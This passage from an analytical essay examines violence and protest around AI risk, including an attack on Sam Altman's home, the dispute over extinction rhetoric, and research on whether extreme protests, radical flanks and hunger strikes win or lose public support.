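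Illness and rhetoric can also contribute to violence together. A person in a psychotic state may be looking for an explanation of a terrible feeling, and public warnings can supply both a danger and a list of people to blame. Without the warnings, the same person might have found another target or hurt nobody. Even if a court accepts everything Ward has said about Moreno-Gama's health, the case against him can't show which would have happened.

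McCauley and Moskalenko suggested in 2014 that lone attackers tend to fit one of two profiles. Some are isolated, mentally ill and have a grievance. Others feel the suffering of strangers so strongly that they think they have a duty to act. Ward's account of Moreno-Gama suggests the first profile, though the document attributed to him also refers to a duty to act. Ward also said he had been "publicly advocating for peaceful measures" against the danger of AI.

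A closed group can remove the ordinary checks on a bad idea, as illness does for a lone attacker. People who talk only to others who agree with them tend to become more extreme, a well-established effect that psychologists call group polarisation. The Zizians had left or lost most of the people who might have objected. Kirchner's colleagues did object, which is probably why the public knows about him.

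Campaigners most often say that people turn to violence because they lose faith in lawful routes, since this implies that governments should listen to campaigners. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, told Goldman that the Luddites turned to violence after people in power ignored their concerns about machinery. This explanation fits Kirchner's case, but Australian climate supporters who doubted that their movement could succeed did not have stronger radical intentions, which counts against the idea that despair drives people to extremes.

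### The dispute over rhetoric

Two days after the firebombing, Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that "the doomers need to take a serious look at what they have helped incite". Jenkins also asked the country to reflect on "incendiary rhetoric" about AI. Nirit Weiss-Blatt pointed out that there had been warning signs since the lockdown at OpenAI five months earlier, and asked how long the people spreading panic expected to avoid responsibility.

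People replying to Krishnan noted that AI executives have given similar warnings. Altman himself had said that AI could cause mass destruction. If frightening predictions incite violence, the companies share the blame. An executive's prediction may be more alarming than a protester's because the executive knows the technology.

Altman's response was more measured than Krishnan's. Hours after the attack, he published a photograph of his husband and their small child, hoping it would discourage the next attacker. He wrote that "fear and anxiety about AI is justified" and asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics". Campaigners can avoid calling particular people murderers, even though an honest warning of extinction may never sound calm.

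Unlike the critics, PauseAI argues that organised, peaceful movements help prevent violence. It says frightened people look for something to do, and that without such movements they would be "isolated, desperate individuals acting alone". Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, likewise told Goldman that nonviolent organising gives people "something other than violence to do". Agustín Covarrubias, who helps run Kairos, a nonprofit that encourages people to work on AI risk, didn't think it appropriate to blame the AI safety community. But he said people can misread arguments about such high stakes as justifying extreme action, so preventing radicalisation has to be "an active, ongoing effort".

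Both causal claims are plausible, and the cases can't settle either. Moreno-Gama had read warnings of extinction, as the critics' account requires, but so had millions of peaceful people. He never took part in the peaceful movement available to him, which PauseAI can cite as evidence that isolation was the problem. A critic can reply that the movement's existence didn't stop him. Nobody can count the people whom marches or petitions have kept from violence.

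There are also far too few cases to show a trend. If Moreno-Gama is guilty and acted from fear of extinction, that makes one attack in a year. Assuming such attacks happen at random at a steady rate, this is consistent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, with a true rate of anything from one every 40 years to more than five a year. A second attack next year would hardly narrow that range.

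Even if very few listeners turn violent, the people giving the warnings still need to think about their audience. If one listener in 50 million reacted with violence, a message that reached 100 million people would lead to two attacks on average. But causing an attack is different from being to blame for it. If a newspaper accurately reported a company's crimes and this provoked someone to attack the company's managers, most people would blame the attacker. They would judge the newspaper more harshly if it had exaggerated the crimes or hinted that the managers deserved to be attacked.

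The cases offer some guidance on noticing danger early. In a 2014 study of the same 119 lone attackers, Gill, John Horgan and Paige Deckert found that about 64 per cent had told family or friends that they intended to take part in terrorism. Kirchner's colleagues heard what he said and went to the police. When Moreno-Gama asked Stop AI's moderators about discussing violence, they gave him the right answer, but he then went quiet and they had no further contact with him. Campaign groups could decide in advance who will follow up privately when a stranger asks a question like that, and when to tell the police.

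## Do drastic acts win support or lose it?

Yudkowsky's argument against violence and Samin's argument against the hunger strikes both depend on the prediction that drastic acts will put people off. Researchers have tested this prediction on other movements, mostly the climate and animal rights movements. People nearly always think less of a group that does something extreme. The effect on the rest of the movement and on its cause is less clear.

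### The group and its cause

Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff (2020), in *The activist's dilemma*, reported six experiments in which Americans learned about either a moderate or an extreme protest. They called a protest extreme if people saw it as harmful to others, highly disruptive or both, such as blocking a highway or vandalising property. The experiments had 3,399 participants, according to Dolan (2020), in *New psychology research finds extreme protest actions reduce popular support*. People supported the movement less after learning about an extreme protest in all six experiments, and supported its central cause less in five.

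Sympathisers reacted in much the same way. Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that conservatives became less supportive of anti-abortion activists who blocked the entrance to a clinic, and liberals became less supportive of anti-Trump protesters who stopped cars heading to a rally. People tended to think the extreme acts were immoral, which made them feel less connected to the protesters and less inclined to see themselves as part of the same group.

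Feinberg and colleagues also surveyed 121 activists. All but seven were at least somewhat willing to take extreme action, and they generally thought it would increase public support. The researchers allow that extreme action may not reduce support in some cases, such as a revolt against a dictatorship. Faunalytics' *Extreme And Effective Aren’t The Same* adds that opinion may shift towards protesters if the state represses them violently.

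European studies agree that extreme protests reduce support for the group that stages them, but disagree about whether they reduce support for its cause. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* reports an experiment with 8,001 French people. Participants read about a peaceful march, the occupation of an office building, a blockade of public transport or damage to infrastructure, or were in a control group. Reading about the extreme protests reduced support for the activists, willingness to join the climate movement and support for policies such as a carbon tax, and the reductions were larger for more extreme acts.

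By contrast, Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two studies, of 178 Australian students and 511 British adults, in which blockading and defacing property turned people against the activists but not against the wider movement. *Worth the Risk?* (Joly, Wagner and Carstens, 2025) likewise found that people disliked mass obstruction but did not become significantly less supportive of the climate cause. The French experiment was much larger than the Australian and British studies, so it could detect a small loss of support that they would miss. Drastic acts therefore probably do damage the cause, but only modestly.

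### How a radical group can help a moderate one

The radical flank effect is the effect of a movement's extreme members on support for its moderate members. It can be positive, if the moderates look reasonable by comparison, or negative, if people blame them for what the radicals do.

*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two experiments in which reading about a radical group increased support for a moderate one. Participants read first about a group whose demands and tactics varied, then about a second group that was always moderate. The first experiment, on animal rights, had 1,116 participants. In the radical version, the first group blocked traffic and office entrances, vandalised streets and delivery trucks, and sometimes advocated violence. The second experiment, on climate change, had 1,656 participants,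 and its radical group damaged company property and attacked employees' cars.

In the animal rights experiment, average support for the moderate group was 5.25 out of 7 when the other group used radical tactics and 5.01 when it used moderate ones. In the climate experiment, the figures were 73.2 and 69.3 out of 100. Both differences are small, at about 0.14 standard deviations. After reading about a more extreme group, people saw the moderate group as less radical and identified with it more. Support for broader policies did not fall in either experiment.

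Radical tactics still hurt the group that used them. In the animal rights experiment, they lowered that group's support from 3.94 to 2.99, a loss about four times as large as the other group's gain. Both sets of findings can be true, because a blockade can make Stop AI less popular while making PauseAI more popular. *Do Words Matter* (Testori, 2026) points out that research on radical flanks studies how people compare groups, which is a different question from how they judge one group's act.

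| Experiments | Extreme acts | The group responsible | The cause | A moderate group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feinberg and colleagues | Blocking roads, vandalism | Lost support | Lost support in five of six | Not tested |
| Simpson and colleagues, animal rights | Blockades, vandalism, calls for violence | Lost support | No change | Gained 0.14 standard deviations |
| Simpson and colleagues, climate | Property damage, attacks on cars | Lost support | No change | Gained 0.14 standard deviations |
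| French experiment | Occupation, blockade, damage to infrastructure | Lost support | Lost support | No gain |

Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that their design favoured a positive result, because participants read about the two groups one after the other. Everyone read about a moderate group and one other group, either radical or moderate, so the experiments don't show that a moderate group is better off with radical allies than with none.

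The French researchers looked for the same benefit and didn't find it. They had a good chance of detecting an effect as small as 0.14 if they divided their participants evenly among the five conditions. *The Radical Flank*, by Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, reports another pair of experiments, with 485 people in Britain and 455 in the United States. A radical flank helped the moderates in only one of the two experiments.

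A 2025 review by Chamberlain and Madsen found that radicals can have both positive and negative effects on moderates, according to the University of Hamburg's *Study of the month*. The review concluded that a negative effect is more likely when the radicals are violent. Radical action may therefore help moderates, but not reliably, so helping them is a poor main reason for a campaigner to break the law.

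### The Just Stop Oil surveys

Just Stop Oil was a British group that wanted the government to stop licensing new oil and gas projects. In November 2022 its members climbed the gantries over the M25, the motorway around London, and disrupted traffic for much of a week. Social Change Lab surveyed 1,741 people just before the protest and 1,415 of them again afterwards. *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues, 2024) reports the results.

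The share of people who supported Friends of the Earth, an older and more moderate environmental organisation, rose from 50.3 to 52.9 per cent. People whose awareness of Just Stop Oil had grown more also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, by 0.09 points for each extra point of awareness.

However, average awareness rose by only 0.21 points, because most people had already heard of Just Stop Oil. Multiplying the two figures gives a gain of about 0.02 points. Even if the link is entirely causal, the protest explains only about a third of the small rise (0.06 points) in average support for Friends of the Earth.

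The link may not be causal, because the COP27 climate summit took place at the same time, and people who followed the news closely that fortnight would have heard more about both the protest and the climate. Social Change Lab replies that news of the summit should also have made people who noticed Just Stop Oil more supportive of climate policies, which didn't happen. That is a reasonable answer, but it also means that the protest did not visibly increase support for the policies it was about. Among people with little sympathy for Friends of the Earth, those more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to support climate policies less, although this result was not statistically significant when the researchers looked only at changes over the fortnight.

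*Disruptive climate protests in the UK didn't lead to a loss* describes an earlier survey that also found no general backlash against climate policies. The protests at the time had mostly targeted oil depots, which inconvenienced fewer members of the public.

Protests can affect more than public opinion. In 2024 a court sentenced Roger Hallam, one of Just Stop Oil's founders, to five years in prison for conspiring to organise the M25 protest, and an appeal court later reduced this to four. In March 2025 the group announced that it would end its disruptive protests, saying that its demand had become government policy. The Labour Party had promised to issue no new licences before it won the 2024 election, but nobody has shown how much the protests contributed to that promise. Social Change Lab makes a similar case for Insulate Britain, whose road blockades were unpopular but, according to Transformer,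 drew attention to home insulation and helped more moderate groups win policy changes.

### Attention and persuasion

Ozden, in *Feinberg et al., 2020*, objects that experiments leave out the main reason for an extreme protest, which is that far more people hear about it. Everyone in an experiment reads about the march or the blockade, even though almost nobody would read about the march in real life.

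Suppose 100,000 people hear about a march and it wins over 2 per cent of them, while 2 million hear about a blockade and it wins over 0.5 per cent. The blockade gains 10,000 supporters and the march only 2,000, even though the march is more persuasive. But if the blockade puts off 0.5 per cent of its audience, it loses 10,000 supporters, and the extra publicity has made things worse.

Ozden's objection therefore works only if hearing about an extreme protest leaves people more supportive than no protest would. Feinberg and colleagues compared extreme protests with moderate ones, so their results don't rule this out. In the French experiment, however, extreme protests lowered support compared with a control group. Publicity could still help by making politicians deal with a subject they had been ignoring, whatever the public thought of the protesters.

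### Violent and nonviolent campaigns

Stop AI's favourite evidence comes from *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), in which the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006. The nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 per cent of the time and the violent ones 26 per cent. Chenoweth and Stephan think the main reason is that peaceful campaigns attract far more people, including people the government depends on, such as soldiers and civil servants.

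Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan's *Why Civil Resistance Works* counts a campaign as nonviolent if it relied mainly on peaceful methods, but real movements are often mixed. The struggle against apartheid in South Africa counts as a nonviolent success, although the African National Congress had an armed wing. Alexei Anisin argued in 2020 that the data left out some campaigns and that many of the supposedly nonviolent ones involved rioting. After he added and reclassified cases, strictly peaceful campaigns no longer had such a clear advantage. The data also exclude campaigns that never reached 1,000 people, so peaceful movements that never caught on don't count as failures. And people may choose peaceful methods when they already have a good chance of winning.

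Nonviolent revolutions have also become less likely to succeed. Chenoweth reported in 2020 that about 65 per cent had succeeded in the 1990s but less than 34 per cent since 2010. Violent revolutions did even worse, at about 8 per cent, so the decline does not suggest that violence works better.

The bigger difficulty for campaigners against AI is that nearly all these campaigns sought to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or win independence. A government can fall when its own people stop obeying it, but an AI company can keep the money, chips and few thousand willing employees it needs even while millions of people dislike it. Chenoweth also found that campaigns almost never failed if at least 3.5 per cent of the population took part at their peak. In the United States that would be about 12 million people, 40,000 times as many as attended the largest AI safety protest up to February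 2026.

Chenoweth and Kurt Schock also used data of this kind to study radical flanks. In 2015 they found that an armed group fighting for the same cause neither helped nor hurt peaceful campaigns overall, though it tended to reduce the number of people who took part in them. The study compared organised armed groups, so it gives no success rate for lone attackers, who are presumably much less likely to change a government's policy.

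### When hunger strikes have worked

Hunger strikers have tended to succeed when they demanded something specific from someone who could grant it, and when people whose opinion mattered to that person already sympathised. In 2021, New York taxi drivers went on hunger strike over loans they had taken out to buy their licences. They wanted the city to guarantee reduced loans, which it could do. Several well-known politicians joined them, and the city agreed within about two weeks.

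In 1952 Potti Sreeramulu fasted to demand a separate state for Telugu speakers in India. Many people in the region already wanted one. He died, riots followed, and within days the prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, announced that the government would create the state.

These conditions don't guarantee success. Irom Sharmila refused food for 16 years to demand the repeal of a law that gave Indian soldiers special powers in Manipur and other areas. Her demand was specific and Parliament could have granted it, but her supporters were mostly in a small, distant state. The authorities kept her alive by force-feeding her, and the law was still in place when she ended her fast in 2016. Ten Irish republican prisoners died on hunger strike in 1981 without winning the political status they wanted. But their deaths greatly increased support for their movement among Irish nationalists, many of whom had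 sympathised with them from the start.

Two groups of climate hunger strikers in Berlin made demands of Olaf Scholz. In 2021 young activists asked the candidates for chancellor, including Scholz, to talk with them in public. The day before the election, Scholz promised a conversation, which took place that November. In 2024 another group wanted Scholz, by then chancellor, to make a statement about the severity of the climate crisis. He refused, and they ended their strike without it. Both requests were specific and would have been easy for him to meet, but in 2021 he was about to face an election.

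These cases are all well known, and people tend to forget hunger strikes that achieve nothing, so the true success rate is probably lower than they suggest. By the same standards, Callender's request for a warning on Anthropic's products is a reasonable choice of demand, because it is specific and the company could meet it. But Callender lacks a large group of sympathisers whom Anthropic must avoid upsetting.

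### How the public sees AI protesters

Nobody appears to have published a poll on what the public thinks of AI hunger strikers, blockades of AI companies or the April 2026 attack on Altman's home. The nearest evidence is about AI in general or political violence in general.

Much of the public sympathises with complaints about AI. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports an October poll in which a majority held each view. But people who oppose data centres may still dislike protesters who block the entrance to one.

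Most Americans reject political violence, though the wording of the question matters. In YouGov's *Political Violence and Free Speech* (2026), a survey taken about two weeks after the attack, 84 per cent said politicians were never justified in calling for violence against their enemies, and 5 per cent said they sometimes were. In the Harvard Youth Poll (2025), which listed particular circumstances, 39 per cent of young Americans accepted political violence in at least one. The most widely accepted was a government violating people's rights, at 28 per cent. Neither survey covered violence against companies. People who see AI as a violation of their rights might answer differently, but these figures suggest that an attacker is unlikely to win public approval.

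Some evidence suggests that people blame the wider movement for what individuals do. Fortune (2026) reported that commentators blamed many parties after the attack, including Stop AI, which the accused man had never joined. The writer Anton Leicht had already warned that building a popular movement would expose serious organisations to "association with perceived crackpot protesters", according to Transformer. However, this evidence comes from commentators rather than the general public, and no survey has shown whether support for AI regulation fell after the attack.

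### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Some critics object to the movement's message more than to its tactics. In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) responds to calls for a slowdown from Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk. She argues that, whatever they really believe, talking about extinction gives them a convenient way to avoid discussing the harm AI already does. She finds the timing suspicious because opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing across the political spectrum.

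In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball argues that the AI industry has imposed the extinction story on everyone else. He writes that journalists repeated the warnings of Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger with little scrutiny because they assumed that the people who build AI must understand it best. In his view, people who argue over whether the risk is 10 per cent or 1 per cent have already accepted the industry's framing.

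Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?*, extend the criticism to protesters. They argue that "AI" covers many different technologies, and that protesting against it as a single, almost living thing draws attention away from the companies and people responsible for particular harms. Like other sceptics, they suspect that alarm works as marketing for AI companies.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of this criticism in a 2025 paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. In three experiments with 10,800 people in total, participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described immediate harms such as bias, or emphasised its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms. Whichever headlines they read, people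 were much more worried about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

This is good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry, so that fear of extinction crowds out everything else. The October poll is consistent with this, since most Americans still opposed more data centres after a month of headlines about extinction. But reading a few headlines is not the same as months of news coverage. Hoes and Gilardi also measured what individuals worried about, whereas much of the critics' case concerns institutions. A parliament has limited time and a newspaper has one front page, so extinction could displace other subjects even if people still worry about them.

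The experiments also can't show whether the extinction story benefits the industry. Lennard herself notes that AI shares had fallen during that month's warnings, which is some evidence against the claim that alarm is good marketing, although a few days of share prices prove little. Ball's complaint about expertise is a separate issue, since someone can accept that extinction stories don't distract people and still think that journalists should question the AI researchers who tell them.

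### Which findings apply to AI

The finding most likely to apply to AI is that an extreme protest reduces support for the group responsible. This has held for several causes, in several countries, and among sympathisers as well as opponents. There is no obvious reason why AI would be different.

The benefit to moderates is less likely to apply to AI groups, because it depends on people being able to tell moderates from radicals. By the end of the M25 protest, 92 per cent of British adults said they had heard of Just Stop Oil, and Friends of the Earth was decades old. Social Change Lab suggests that the effect may work best in large movements with clear divisions. Few people could explain the difference between PauseAI and Stop AI, which have similar names. PauseAI publicly criticises illegal protests, which can make people more likely to see a contrast.

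A group's demands affect its support, as its tactics do. In the animal rights experiment, a radical demand lowered support for the group making it by 1.93 points out of 7, twice the loss from radical tactics, and didn't significantly raise support for the moderates. If the same is true of AI, Stop AI may lose more support by calling for the destruction of every model as capable as GPT-4 than by blocking doors, and the demand may not help PauseAI.

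Effects on the cause are harder to predict. Willer and his colleagues think an extreme protest is unlikely to change people's minds about a question the public has debated for decades, such as abortion. Most people have only recently begun to hear that AI could cause extinction and have never studied the argument. They may judge it largely by the people making it, so a protest they find repellent could do more damage than it would to an older cause. A little-known movement also has more to gain from publicity, but this reason for drastic protest is weaker now than it was in 2025, because Coxon's warning has reached tens of millions of people and the Senate.

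None of these experiments tested a hunger strike. People turned against the extreme protesters largely because they thought it immoral to harm or obstruct others, and someone fasting on a pavement does neither. The research on blockades therefore gives little support to Samin's prediction that the public would see hunger strikers as cranks. It doesn't refute the prediction either, since people can think a protester has done nothing wrong and still not believe what the protester says.
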